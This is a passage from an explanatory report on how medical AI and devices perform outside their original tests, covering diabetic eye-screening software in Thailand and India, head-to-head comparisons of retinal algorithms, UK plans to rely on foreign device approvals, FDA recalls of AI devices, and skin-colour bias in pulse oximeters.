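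Results were worse at a screening unit in Derby, where AI software recalled more women than the human readers did and missed significantly more cancers, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Study: AI still not ready for routine use in mammography*. The University of Glasgow notes that the UK National Screening Committee does not recommend AI for the NHS breast screening programme because it considers the evidence too limited and too weak.

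### A new cut-off or a new model

The Scottish AI mostly needed a new cut-off, because its scores had shifted but were still high for most of the women with cancer. The new cut-off did not fully fix the problem, as the AI's recall rate of 13.0% was still well above the service's 5.0%. This comparison slightly disadvantages the AI, which was working alone, without a radiologist to overrule it.

No cut-off would have fixed the original sepsis model at Michigan. Before doctors began to act, it scored patients who later developed sepsis no higher than other patients, so moving the cut-off would only have traded false alarms for missed cases. Epic had to build a different model, and hospitals then had to train it and choose their own cut-offs.

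A hospital can find out which repair it needs by measuring the AUROC on its own patients, using only scores that arrive early enough to be useful. If the AUROC matches the original tests but the number of alarms is wrong, a new cut-off should be enough. If the AUROC has fallen, the hospital needs a better model or a less demanding use for the one it has. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest using the revised sepsis model to list patients whom nurses should watch more closely. As an alarm for sepsis in the next 12 hours, the model gives 21 to 35 alerts for each true one. Over a whole hospital stay it gives four to eight, which may be good enough for such a list.

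## Diabetic eye screening software from the laboratory to Thailand and India

A new cut-off can't help a patient whose image the software rejects before giving it a score. Google ran into this problem in Thailand with a system that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels at the back of the eye. The disease is a leading cause of preventable blindness, and prompt treatment greatly reduces the risk of losing sight. A nurse photographs the retina, and the software grades how far the disease has advanced. The system had an ordinary European device approval and never went through a regulatory sandbox. Researchers have followed it from tests on stored images in 2016 to a screening service in India that has used it on more than 600,000 people.

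### From stored images to a European approval

Eye doctors grade diabetic retinopathy as absent, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. In the proliferative stage, fragile new blood vessels start to grow. Doctors also look for macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. Screening programmes commonly refer patients with macular oedema or at least moderate retinopathy.

In 2016, Google researchers trained a neural network on over 128,000 graded images. The network detected referable disease with a sensitivity above 96% and a specificity above 93% on two separate sets of images, according to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*. A later test used 25,326 stored images from Thailand's national screening programme. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* reports that the software caught 97% of referable cases,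 while the programme's human graders caught 74%. The software's specificity was slightly lower, at 96% compared with the graders' 98%.

This was good evidence that the model could read retinal images from Thai patients. But all 25,326 images were gradable, so the test couldn't measure how often the software would reject an image taken in a Thai clinic.

Verily, Google's sister company, announced in 2019 that the system had a CE mark, which allows a device to be sold in Europe. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that the mark also covered Thailand, and that Google was still waiting for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The article notes that both approvals focused on accuracy and required no evidence that a device improved patients' health. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* lists three systems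 that the FDA had cleared for this task by 2026, all from other companies.

### Eleven clinics in Thailand

Thailand had a strong reason to try the software. It had only 200 retina specialists for about 4.5 million people with diabetes, and its health ministry wanted to screen 60% of these patients every year. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the images to a specialist, often in batches covering several weeks. The specialist usually took another week or two to reply, though nurses could get a faster opinion on a worrying image by instant message. The software could give a result in under ten minutes.

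Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied what happened when nurses started using it. Over eight months they regularly visited 11 clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces, where they watched the screening and interviewed the staff.

The software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Retinal Physician gives a range of 8% to 39%, which probably reflects differences between clinics. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. *From Proof of Concept to Production*, a letter in a machine-learning newsletter, notes that in some clinics they took the pictures with the ceiling lights on. Pupils shrink in bright rooms, and a small pupil lets less of the camera's flash reach the retina. Drops that widen the pupil help, but they take time and blur the patient's vision for a few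 hours.

Slow internet connections caused a different kind of failure, because the software ran on remote servers and each image had to be uploaded first. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that her clinic had screened only ten of them in two hours.

At first, a patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard for people who had no car or couldn't take time off work. Nurses who could see nothing wrong in the image were also annoyed, and some spent time retaking or editing photographs, hoping the software would accept them. Many of these nurses could recognise a healthy retina, even if they couldn't grade a diseased one. One said, "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it."

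The nurses did see benefits. Some hoped the software's results would persuade doctors who dismissed the nurses' own readings. Beede told MIT Technology Review that one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, was "unstoppable" with the tool.

### How a rejected image can harm a patient

Rejecting a blurred image is sensible, because a guess could result in a wrong all-clear and the patient could lose their sight. It also keeps the software's measured accuracy from falling, because researchers usually calculate sensitivity and specificity only from the images it accepts. A developer could raise both figures by making the quality filter stricter, but more patients would then leave the clinic without a result.

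Suppose 1,000 people attend screening and 100 of them need a specialist. The software rejects 21% of images from ill and healthy people alike. On the rest, it has 97% sensitivity and 96% specificity.

| Per 1,000 patients | Ill (100) | Healthy (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Image rejected | 21 | 189 |
| Image graded, patient flagged | 77 | 28 |
| Image graded, patient cleared | 2 | 683 |

If the clinic refers everyone whose image the software rejects, 189 healthy people travel unnecessarily because of poor images and 28 because of false alarms. The usual specificity figure includes only the 28. The clinic also refers 21 ill people without telling them that anything is wrong, so some of them may not go.

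The share of ill people who reach a specialist is

g × s × f + (1 − g) × r

where g is the share of images the software accepts, s is its sensitivity, f is the share of flagged patients who attend their appointment, and r is the share of patients with rejected images who attend theirs. If f is 80% and r is 50%, about 72% of the ill people in this example reach a specialist, although the software's sensitivity is 97%. Raising the sensitivity to 99% would add about one percentage point. Raising r to 80%, perhaps by paying for transport, would add six.

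### Good accuracy in the same programme

Beede and colleagues did their fieldwork alongside a trial of the system's accuracy. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, reported the trial's results for 7,651 patients screened at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The software gave a result during the visit, and a regional retina specialist checked every image as a safeguard.

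The software's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4% (95% interval 87.1–95.0%), and its specificity was 95.4%. The regional specialists had a sensitivity of 84.8% and almost the same specificity. The trial excluded people who already had a diagnosis of severe disease, had undergone laser treatment or retinal surgery, or couldn't be photographed, so it provides less evidence about those patients.

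The disappointing and encouraging reports from Thailand therefore largely measured different things in the same programme, rather than describing a bad model that Google later repaired. The fieldwork examined what happened to patients and nurses, while the trial tested whether the software's answers were right.

According to *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020), the researchers amended the study's protocol so that eye specialists reviewed each rejected image together with the patient's medical records. Only patients who still seemed to need an examination had to travel. The change spared people journeys, missed work and worry without altering the model's sensitivity or specificity.

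Even so, the sites referred 31.5% of patients because of disease, an ungradable image or poor eyesight. In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary on the trial, Yuan and Lee (2022) argue that several of the software's expected benefits were still unproven, such as immediate results making patients more likely to attend a referral. They also note that Thailand's usual graders are not retina specialists, so a service that used them for the second check might do worse than the trial. An accurate referral also does little good if the local health system can't treat the patient.

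### India after 600,000 patients

The largest follow-up comes from the southern Indian state of Tamil Nadu, where Aravind Eye Hospitals used the system in routine care. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) drew random samples about once a quarter from January 2019 to July 2023, for a total of 4,537 patients at 45 sites, with one image from each. Three American eye doctors graded each image, and their agreed grade served as the correct answer.

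On gradable images, the software had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for severe or proliferative disease. It graded four of these cases as only moderate, but moderate disease also led to a referral, so it missed none of the 146 severe or proliferative cases outright. It missed 3.7% of cases under a wider definition of sight-threatening disease that included macular oedema.

Brant and colleagues estimate from these results that the service has referred at least 22,200 people with severe or proliferative disease. There were no misses among 146 cases, but the true miss rate could still be about 2%, which would be around 450 people among 22,200.

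Brant and colleagues also collected earlier results for the same system. The table below uses the high-sensitivity setting for 2016 and the older of two models for the 2019 Indian test.

| Test | Disease to be detected | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored US images, 2016 | Referable | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| Stored French images, 2016 | Referable | 96.1% | 93.9% |
| Stored Thai images, 2019 | Moderate or worse | 96.9% | 95.6% |
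| Two groups of Indian patients, 2019 | Moderate or worse | 88.9% and 92.1% | 92.2% and 95.2% |
| Thai clinics, 2018–20 | Sight-threatening | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| Indian service, 2019–23 | Sight-threatening | 95.9% | 94.9% |

Definitions of disease differ between the rows, so small gaps in accuracy mean little, but accuracy never fell as sharply as it did for the sepsis model. The largest change over time was in a Thai study of two successive screening rounds, where sensitivity fell from 95.0% to 90.1%, possibly because the first round had already found the most obvious cases.

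The Indian figures probably overstate the software's performance somewhat. The sample included only images on which all three graders reached a consensus, which would tend to exclude the hardest ones. The graders judged macular oedema from photographs, although a three-dimensional scan is more reliable. Most of the authors worked for Google or Verily, or for Aravind, which runs the service.

The model's developers had trained it partly on images from Indian hospitals, so Thailand is the better test of whether it works somewhere new.

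### The rejections continued

The software rejected 20.9% of the Indian images, about the same share as in Thailand. It rejected 32.5% of images from people over 60 and 14.9% from younger people, probably because older people more often have cataracts and pupils that don't open widely. A clinic with older patients should therefore expect more rejections from the same software and camera. (These are shares of images. The share of patients affected could be lower because staff retook bad photographs, or higher because one unreadable eye was enough for a referral.)

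Staff handled bad images differently than in the early months in Thailand. They took up to three photographs of each eye, and if all of them failed, they gave the patient drops to widen the pupils and tried again. At the small "vision centres", a technician examined the patient and an eye doctor reviewed the case remotely. At the large hospitals, an eye doctor examined everyone in person. Only the diabetes clinics relied on the photograph and the software without a full eye examination.

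The Indian data also suggest how much the Thai protocol change could help. The software rejected 947 images, but the eye doctors found only 596 ungradable, so they could read at least 351 (37%) of the rejected images. If specialists in a Thai clinic did equally well, they could spare at least a third of patients with rejected images an automatic referral, and perhaps more if they could consult medical records. But this would take up specialists' time, and Thailand wanted the software because it had so few specialists.

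Google could also relax the quality filter. Brant and colleagues say they set it strictly to protect grading accuracy, and that each institution could in principle choose its own setting. A strict filter suits a hospital with an eye doctor on site, but a village clinic might prefer a looser one, provided it first checks how many extra mistakes that causes.

### Seven products on veterans' images

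Google's results may not hold for other retinal software. For *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (2021), Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues invited 23 companies to test their products on 311,604 images from 23,724 American veterans in Seattle and Atlanta. Five companies completed the study with a total of seven algorithms, all of which had regulatory approval or were already in clinical use somewhere.

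The algorithms' sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and their specificity from 60% to 84%, measured against the original human grades. Specialists then regraded a sample of 735 visits. On that sample, only one algorithm did about as well as the veterans' graders on both measures. Another caught 74% of proliferative cases, the most dangerous kind, while the human graders caught all of those with gradable images.

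These figures aren't directly comparable with Google's, because the veterans' service refers people with even mild disease, which is harder to see. But the companies knew about this rule and could adjust their software to the service's cameras and images beforehand. All seven algorithms also analyzed the same images, so the differences between them must come from the products.

Alarms were correct more often in Seattle (42–63%) than in Atlanta (25–39%). Much of the gap may simply reflect how many visits were ungradable, since the software was supposed to refer those too. Human graders found 16.2% of visits ungradable in Seattle, where staff didn't routinely widen patients' pupils, and 2.5% in Atlanta, where they did. The disease itself was almost equally common, at 13.7% of visits in Seattle and 12.3% in Atlanta. In total, about 30% of Seattle's visits called for a referral, compared with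 15% of Atlanta's. An algorithm with 75% sensitivity and 75% specificity in both cities would then be right in 56% of its Seattle alarms and 35% of its Atlanta ones. The University of Washington's *AI algorithms detect diabetic eye disease inconsistently* calls the variation between the two cities surprising and suggests that algorithms may need more varied training images.

### Eight approved products in London

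A larger comparison from England found a similar spread among products with the same kind of approval. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025), in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, ran eight CE-marked systems on images from about 200,000 screening visits in north-east London. All eight caught between 95.8% and 99.5% of proliferative cases, the most severe form of the disease, but their false alarm rates ranged from 4% to 61% among people with no visible retinopathy.

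In a population that was 32% White, 39% South Asian and 17% Black, each system's sensitivity for severe disease usually differed by less than two percentage points between ethnic groups, which is reassuring. Age mattered more for false alarms. Among people who didn't need a referral, one system flagged 25% of those aged 30 to 44 and 66% of those aged 75 or over. If a region with older patients chose this system because of its results in a young population, the false alarms could overwhelm its graders.

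The London data also show software accepting images it should have rejected, the opposite of Google's failure. Human graders found about 5,600 visits ungradable, or 3% of the total, in a programme that widens every patient's pupils. The published totals imply that one system, EyeArt, flagged roughly 96% of these visits for human attention, while another, MONA, flagged only about 36%. MONA may have read some of the images correctly. But if nobody had checked its negative results, the patients it didn't flag would have received an all-clear based on images that trained people couldn't read. MONA also had the fewest false alarms, so a buyer who looked only at specificity would have ranked it first.

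Both research teams invited Google, but its system took part in neither comparison. Rudnicka and colleagues suggest that some companies may have declined because they feared poor results, though there could be other reasons. The evidence that Google's model works well in new places therefore comes mainly from studies that Google helped to fund or write.

### Why this model travelled

Retinal screening is easier to move between countries than predicting sepsis or loan defaults. Doctors in many countries use the same scale for diabetic retinopathy, and a burst vessel looks much the same in Chiang Mai as in California, so there is little concept shift. The software's only input is a photograph, which, unlike a hospital record, can't reflect a local doctor's suspicions. Photograph quality changes most between sites. Google's filter handled much of this covariate shift by rejecting photographs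 that the software might otherwise have graded wrongly. A clinic can count rejections on the first day but might not discover wrong grades for years.

Other systems are now in routine use, with people still checking some of their results. Singapore uses one nationally. Retinal Physician reports that a system tested on 11 years of Scottish records could reduce the share of visits needing human grading to about 44% while detecting 96.6% of visible disease.

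Most research still measures accuracy rather than whether patients keep their sight. One randomised trial came closer by measuring whether young people with diabetes completed an eye examination. All of those offered AI screening during an ordinary appointment completed one, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye-care provider. Among 100 people with the disease, software with 87% sensitivity that examined everyone would find 87, while a doctor who missed no cases but saw only 22 of them would find 22. This comparison slightly overstates the software's benefit, because some of the people it flags won't make the necessary trip to a specialist.

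More screening also creates more demand for treatment. In India, about half of the patients the software flagged for severe or proliferative disease had it, so a clinic had to examine roughly two flagged patients to find one case. If a region adopts the system without enough eye doctors, its waiting list could fill with people who have milder disease or none, while patients who need laser treatment wait behind them.

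## Accepting another country's approval of a medical device

Thai clinics could use Google's eye-screening software because its European CE mark also covered Thailand. Many countries accept foreign approvals of medical devices in this way, and Britain is rewriting its law to do so more often. Unlike sandbox approvals, these are full approvals to sell a device, and they often rest on more evidence than a sandbox test supplies. Regulators have accepted one another's device approvals for long enough that researchers can count some of the failures.

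### Two ways into Britain

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices in the UK. Britain has its own approval, the UKCA mark, but few manufacturers depend on it. More than 90% of the devices registered for use in the UK carry a CE mark, according to Healthcare Today's *Government confirms indefinite recognition of CE-marked medical devices* (2026).

Britain has continued to accept the EU's CE mark since leaving the European Union. The UK government's consultation paper *Medical devices regulations* calls this "recognition" and defines it as acceptance without any British review before sale. The EU doesn't accept Britain's own UKCA mark in return, so the recognition isn't mutual.

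For devices approved in Australia, Canada or the United States, the government plans something closer to reliance. Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* (2026) describes three routes in the draft law of May 2026. The manufacturer of a lowest-risk device would declare that the device qualifies and register it. For moderate- and higher-risk devices, the manufacturer would also need a Certificate of International Reliance from a UK approved body, an organisation that the MHRA authorises to assess devices. According to Hogan Lovells' *UK Medical Devices Reform*, a device with this certificate would not need a UKCA mark.

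### What the British assessors would check

*Draft UK Medical Device Amending Regulations* (Abreo, 2026) explains that, to get a certificate, a manufacturer would have to show its overseas authorisation, a certificate for its quality management system and relevant data on the device's record since it went on sale. A quality management system is the set of procedures a company follows to design, make and correct its products.

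The MHRA's 2024 *Statement of policy intent*, which later proposals have replaced, gives more detail about how light these checks could be. Manufacturers of all but the simplest devices would submit a full technical dossier, but reviewers would not read all of it unless something went wrong after sale. They would look at the proof of approval, the plan for post-market monitoring and any reports from that monitoring. For the riskiest devices, they would also want a summary of safety and clinical performance.

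The statement put AI devices on the strictest route. Reviewers would examine the data used to train and test the AI, the checks on how the company had implemented it, and any predetermined change control plan. They might also examine a sample of the clinical data. A hospital that knew about the sepsis alarm would want this kind of review, provided the reviewers asked which patients the test data came from and when the scores were taken.

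Every device had to match the version authorised abroad in its design, manufacture and intended purpose. It also needed English labels and the right voltage and plug. But outside the AI review, the statement did not require the patients in the original studies to resemble British patients.

The MHRA's scheme excluded devices made for one patient, devices that hospitals make for their own use, and software that didn't meet the agency's guidelines on stating an intended purpose. It also excluded any product that the first country had itself accepted by recognising another country's approval. Without that rule, Canada might accept a device because of a European certificate, and Britain might then accept it because of the Canadian approval, even though only the European assessor had examined it.

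The certificate would last as long as the overseas approval. American authorisations generally have no expiry date, so for American devices the MHRA tied the certificate's duration to that of the company's quality management certificate. A company could keep renewing its quality management certificate by following its procedures well, even if its software was becoming less accurate as patients or equipment changed.

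### Duties after sale

Foreign manufacturers have continuing duties in Britain however their devices enter. They must register each device with the MHRA, appoint a UK-based representative (a UK Responsible Person), and follow British rules on post-market monitoring. The current version of those rules took effect in June 2025, according to the MHRA's *Questionnaire on the Impacts of The Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026). The MHRA can still intervene over safety concerns.

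The draft regulations would add a unique device identifier, a code for tracing each product. Abreo reports that, for software, the rules emphasize version control and specify which changes require a new code. This would help with software that changes as often as Upstart's lending model, but not in a case like the Scottish breast screening service, where only the mammography machines changed.

### Software cleared because it resembles older software

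The most common route to market in the United States is the 510(k). The manufacturer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, known as the predicate, and often doesn't need a new clinical trial to do so. Products with no suitable predicate go through either the De Novo route, for new types of low- or moderate-risk device, or premarket approval, which requires the most evidence. Nearly all AI devices authorised in the United States have come through the 510(k).

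The comparison saves a lot of repeated work when two products are alike, but small differences can add up. Suppose each new product may be two percentage points less sensitive than its predicate and still count as equivalent. After five generations, a product could be ten points less sensitive than the first, even though each product counted as equivalent to its predicate.

Britain has changed its mind about software that enters the American market this way.

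| British document | Treatment of 510(k) software |
|---|---|
| Policy statement, 2024 | Excluded, whether or not it uses AI |
| Government response, July 2025 | To be accepted if the company shows "entire equivalence" |
| Draft regulations, May 2026 | US authorisations qualify in general; a new legal test of equivalence appears |

The UK government's *Government response to the consultation on Medical Devices Regulations* (2025) reports that 59% of the 287 respondents supported letting in this software and some implants on that condition. Another 19% opposed it and 22% had no opinion. Businesses sent 162 of the responses and patient groups sent two. Some opponents thought the equivalence test was too strict, while others wanted more scrutiny of software that contains AI.

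Under new British requirements, "entire equivalence" means that the product matches its predicate biologically, technically and clinically. The definition probably comes from Regulation 9A of the 2026 draft, which covers manufacturers that want to use clinical data from another device. As Abreo describes it, Regulation 9A requires the two devices to be comparable in design, materials, performance, principles of operation and clinical use. There must also be no clinically significant difference in safety or performance, unless the manufacturer introduced the difference as an improvement.

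This could be a hard test for AI programs to pass. The seven retinal algorithms that Lee and colleagues compared all did the same job but differed widely in how much disease they caught. A company whose predicate is such an algorithm would need to run both programs on the same patients to show that they perform alike. However, two programs that perform alike in Ohio could both do badly in Birmingham, and showing that they are equivalent wouldn't reveal this.

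Neither Abreo nor Latham & Watkins mentions any exclusion of 510(k) software in the 2026 draft, and the law firm Reed Smith expects 510(k) products to benefit from the scheme. The policy has therefore moved from banning such software to accepting it with conditions, but the conditions might not apply to every product. Latham & Watkins notes that stand-alone medical software would generally remain in Class I, the lowest risk class, in Britain, whereas the EU currently puts it in Class IIa. If American software in Class I can use the lowest-risk route, no approved body will check its equivalence.

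Software sold inside a machine, such as a scan-reading algorithm in a scanner, may also get a lighter check than the same software sold separately. In its list of devices eligible under the 2025 plan, McDermott Will & Emery includes the entire-equivalence condition for stand-alone 510(k) software but not for "active" devices (powered equipment) cleared by the same route.

### The law in December 2026

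Most of this is still a plan. At the start of December 2026, the position in England, Scotland and Wales was as follows.

| Approval the device holds | Status in Great Britain |
|---|---|
| CE mark under the EU's current regulations | Accepted until 30 June 2030; the government intends to remove the time limit |
| CE mark under the older Medical Devices Directive | Accepted until the certificate expires or 30 June 2028, whichever is earlier; the government intends to extend this to the end of the EU's own transition, currently 31 December 2028 |
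| Australian, Canadian or US approval alone | No general reliance route in force; planned for 2028 |

The government announced its decision on CE marks on 21 October. It still needs legislation and Parliament's approval, which the MHRA hopes to have before the end of June 2028, according to EconoTimes' *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices* (2026). Of the 1,056 respondents to the consultation, 608 supported indefinite recognition for every device in scope and 335 opposed it. Another 102 preferred to limit it to devices that Britain puts in the same risk class as the EU or a lower one. Seven of the nine patient groups that responded opposed indefinite recognition, and the government's response records worries about who would be accountable without a British review.

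Latham & Watkins expected the government to adopt the regulations in December 2026, bring them into force in June 2027 and open the reliance route in 2028. Hogan Lovells puts the route's start in mid-2028. Reed Smith gives 2027, the year the regulations as a whole are planned to take effect. Northern Ireland follows EU device rules, so an American company with only a reliance certificate could sell its device in Liverpool but not in Belfast.

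Healthcare Today's *MHRA regulatory reform amendments tabled* (2026) reports that proposed amendments to the government's Health Bill are meant to support information sharing and a future licensing regime for devices. Under its strategy for 2030, the MHRA would rely more on the American regulator and others, according to *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026), and its AI Airlock sandbox is testing new ways of regulating AI devices.

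The two schemes could treat the same AI device differently. In 2024, the MHRA planned to put AI devices with a CE mark through its strictest route and look at their training and test data. Under the October 2026 decision, these devices would need no additional British review. The same device with a Canadian approval instead of a European one might need a certificate from an approved body. There may be good reasons to trust the European assessment more, but the different treatment doesn't show how well either assessment covered British patients.

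### How Australia does it

Australia has relied on overseas device assessments for years. Its regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), accepts European certificates and evidence from several other authorities, including those of the United States, Canada and Japan. A local company, called the sponsor, uses this evidence to apply to add the device to the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods. The TGA makes its own decision and can audit an application first, more often for high-risk devices.

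The ASR artificial hip, made by Johnson & Johnson's DePuy, shows the value of pairing such a scheme with good local follow-up. The hip had a CE mark, and surgeons in many countries used it. Australia's national joint registry, which records hip replacements and any later operations to redo them, showed from 2007 that surgeons were replacing the ASR unusually often. DePuy withdrew the hip in Australia in December 2009 and recalled it worldwide in August 2010.

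Failures of diagnostic software are harder to count than failed hip implants, which are easy to count because the patient comes back for another operation. If the software misses a disease, the patient goes home, and a doctor who finds the disease two years later may never connect it with the earlier result. A registry for software would have to collect final diagnoses and match them to the software's results.

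### Reasons to rely on others

One argument for reliance is that too few people are available to assess devices. Reed Smith says that UK approved bodies already have limited capacity, and that the new rules on diagnostic tests will add to their workload. If they spend six months repeating an Australian review and reach the same answer, they delay patients' access to that device and the assessment of another. The MHRA argues that reliance would free up capacity on the UKCA route for technology that is new to the market, including AI.

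Refusing foreign approvals could also do harm directly. Over nine tenths of registered devices carry a CE mark, so a sudden demand for separate British approval would probably make some manufacturers leave the British market, which is fairly small. Hospitals could then lose access to good equipment, such as ventilators, without becoming any safer under the stricter law.

Sharing evidence also helps regulators detect faults, especially rare ones. Suppose a fault seriously harms one user in 10,000. If 5,000 people in Britain use the device, there is only a 39% chance that at least one of them will be harmed. If regulators pool reports on 50,000 users in several countries, the chance that the reports include at least one harmed user is over 99%.

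That benefit comes from sharing reports, and regulators could share them without accepting each other's approvals. Reliance makes sharing more natural, because a British assessor who sees the device's safety record abroad can ask about any harm that has already appeared. The value of that record depends on how long the device has been on sale, so the timing of approvals matters.

### Devices approved first in Europe

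*Comparison of rates of safety issues and reporting of trial outcomes for medical devices approved in the European Union and United States* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) tested whether it matters which regulator approves a device first. The study followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received a CE mark between 2005 and 2010. Of these, 206 also reached the American market, 129 of them after Europe.

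Safety alerts or recalls later affected 62 of the 232 devices (27%) approved first or only in Europe, compared with 11 of the 77 (14%) approved first in the United States. After adjusting for device type, company size and other factors, Hwang and colleagues estimated that the European-first devices had 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls (95% interval 1.4 to 6.2).

They also looked for the main clinical trials behind 75 devices that counted as major innovations. Companies or researchers had published the results for only 37 of them, so a doctor in another country often couldn't have examined the evidence for herself.

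The comparison is observational, and companies may have taken their riskier products to Europe first because approval was easier there. Also, 103 of the 232 devices had never reached the United States, perhaps in some cases because they would have failed. Whatever the reason, a country that accepts the European decision at once still gets the riskier products, while regulators who wait can learn from what happens to the first patients.

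The EU's current device regulation, which took full effect in 2021, requires more clinical evidence than the directives that governed the devices in this study. Britain plans indefinite recognition only for devices that meet the newer rules, which is a sensible limit. It would be wrong to apply the 2.9 figure to devices approved under the current regulation, or to assume without a new study of the same kind that the tighter rules have removed the difference.

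### Recalls of American AI devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 AI devices that the American regulator, the FDA, had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, had been recalled a total of 182 times. The most common cause was errors in diagnosis or measurement, and devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

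About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. A British approved body that certified a device the day after its American clearance would have had no warning of these faults. If it had waited a year, it could have seen many of them before any British patient was exposed. But waiting would also have delayed the roughly 94% of devices that had no recall, so a blanket delay looks excessive. A more reasonable rule might require a year of foreign use only for devices without a clinical study.

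Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety. In the United States the term covers a software correction as well as a product's removal from the market, and a company that watches its product closely may recall it more often than one that doesn't. An AI that misses more cancers in one group of women than in another may never be recalled if nobody compares its results between groups.

*Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) found no published clinical validation for 226 (43%) of 521 AI devices authorised by the FDA, and found randomised trials for only 22. Companies may have given the FDA data that they never published. A regulator with access to the confidential file could check this, but a hospital usually can't.

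*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) covered 903 devices and found reports of a clinical performance study for only about half. Fewer than a third of those studies gave results by sex, and about a quarter gave them by age group. Without these breakdowns, a British assessor can't reweight a study's results to fit British patients. The approvals of these devices may be valid in the United States but contain too little information for anyone to judge them elsewhere.

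### How skin colour affects a pulse oximeter

The pulse oximeter is much older than any of these devices, and regulators everywhere were familiar with it. It clips to a finger and estimates how much of the haemoglobin in the blood is carrying oxygen. Doctors and nurses use the reading to decide who needs oxygen, who should be in hospital and who can go home. For decades, the device has tended to read too high in people with darker skin.

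The device shines red and infrared light through the finger. Haemoglobin that carries oxygen absorbs less red light and more infrared than haemoglobin that doesn't. With each heartbeat, more arterial blood enters the finger and the light reaching the sensor dips slightly. The device divides the pulsing part of each signal by its steady part, then takes the ratio of the two results:

R = (pulsing red / steady red) / (pulsing infrared / steady infrared)

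It converts R into an oxygen level using a curve that the manufacturer has fitted to measurements on volunteers. A common textbook approximation is

oxygen saturation (%) = 110 − 25R

An R of 0.8, for example, gives 90%.

Dividing one part of the signal by the other doesn't perfectly cancel out the effect of skin pigment. Many engineers thought skin colour wouldn't matter, partly for the good reason that pigment doesn't pulse and so should cancel out. But melanin, the main pigment, absorbs red light more strongly than infrared. It can weaken the signal and slightly change the mix of wavelengths that reaches the blood, and it may also affect the paths light takes through the tissue. Researchers still disagree about how much each effect contributes. If these effects lower R by a tenth, from 0.8 to 0.72, the reading rises from 90% to 92%, which may be enough for a nurse to decide that a patient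 doesn't need oxygen.

If most of the volunteers whose data were used to make the curve had light skin, the curve will fit light skin best. The problem can then remain even if the electronics work perfectly.

### Ten volunteers

The FDA's 2013 guidance on pulse oximeters recommended testing each new model on at least ten healthy adults and collecting at least 200 pairs of measurements. The volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen while researchers compare the device's readings with samples of arterial blood. The guidance also recommended that at least two volunteers, or 15% of the group if that was more, have dark skin.

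The main result was the root-mean-square error. To calculate it, researchers square the difference between each reading and the blood test, average the squares and take the square root. For an ordinary fingertip device, the FDA wanted this error to be no more than three percentage points.

Suppose eight volunteers have light skin, and for them the device is right on average, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. For the two volunteers with dark skin, the errors are equally scattered but the device reads three points too high on average. The overall error is

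√(0.8 × 1.5² + 0.2 × (3² + 1.5²)) = √4.05 ≈ 2.0

The device passes comfortably. For just the two volunteers with dark skin, the error is √11.25, or about 3.4, which would fail. Even if the manufacturer reported that result separately, an assessor could reasonably object that two people are too few to tell whether the error comes from skin colour or from something peculiar to those two people's fingers.

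The volunteers were also healthy. A patient in intensive care may have cold hands and poor circulation, which weaken the pulse in the finger and make the measurement harder for anyone.

### What hospital records showed

Warnings appeared well before the recent controversy. Jubran and Tobin reported in 1990 that oximeters were less accurate in Black patients on ventilators, and in 2005 Bickler and colleagues found that several models read too high in dark-skinned volunteers when their oxygen was low. Neither finding did much to change how regulators tested the devices.

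Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, used existing hospital data. When doctors measure oxygen in a sample of arterial blood, the patient's record often contains an oximeter reading from a few minutes earlier. The study used 10,789 such pairs of measurements from 1,333 white and 276 Black patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, and 37,308 pairs from patients at 178 other hospitals.

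They then picked out the readings between 92% and 96%, which would reassure many doctors, and counted how often the blood test showed a true level below 88%.

| Dangerously low oxygen despite a reading of 92–96% | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| 178 other hospitals | 17.0% | 6.2% |

The oximeters missed low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients. The study used the race in patients' records instead of measuring skin colour, and it included only people ill enough to need an arterial blood test. Its results therefore can't be used as the error rate for someone using an oximeter at home. But the difference was large and in the same direction in both sets of hospitals, and the earlier volunteer studies make skin pigment the most plausible cause.

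The British government commissioned *Equity in Medical Devices* (2024), a review chaired by the public health professor Margaret Whitehead. The panel agreed that pulse oximeters can overestimate oxygen levels in people with darker skin. It found American evidence linking this to delayed treatment and worse outcomes, but no studies showing that it had affected care in the National Health Service. It still recommended that health services warn staff and patients, and that approved bodies ask for enough data from people with different skin tones before they approve a device.

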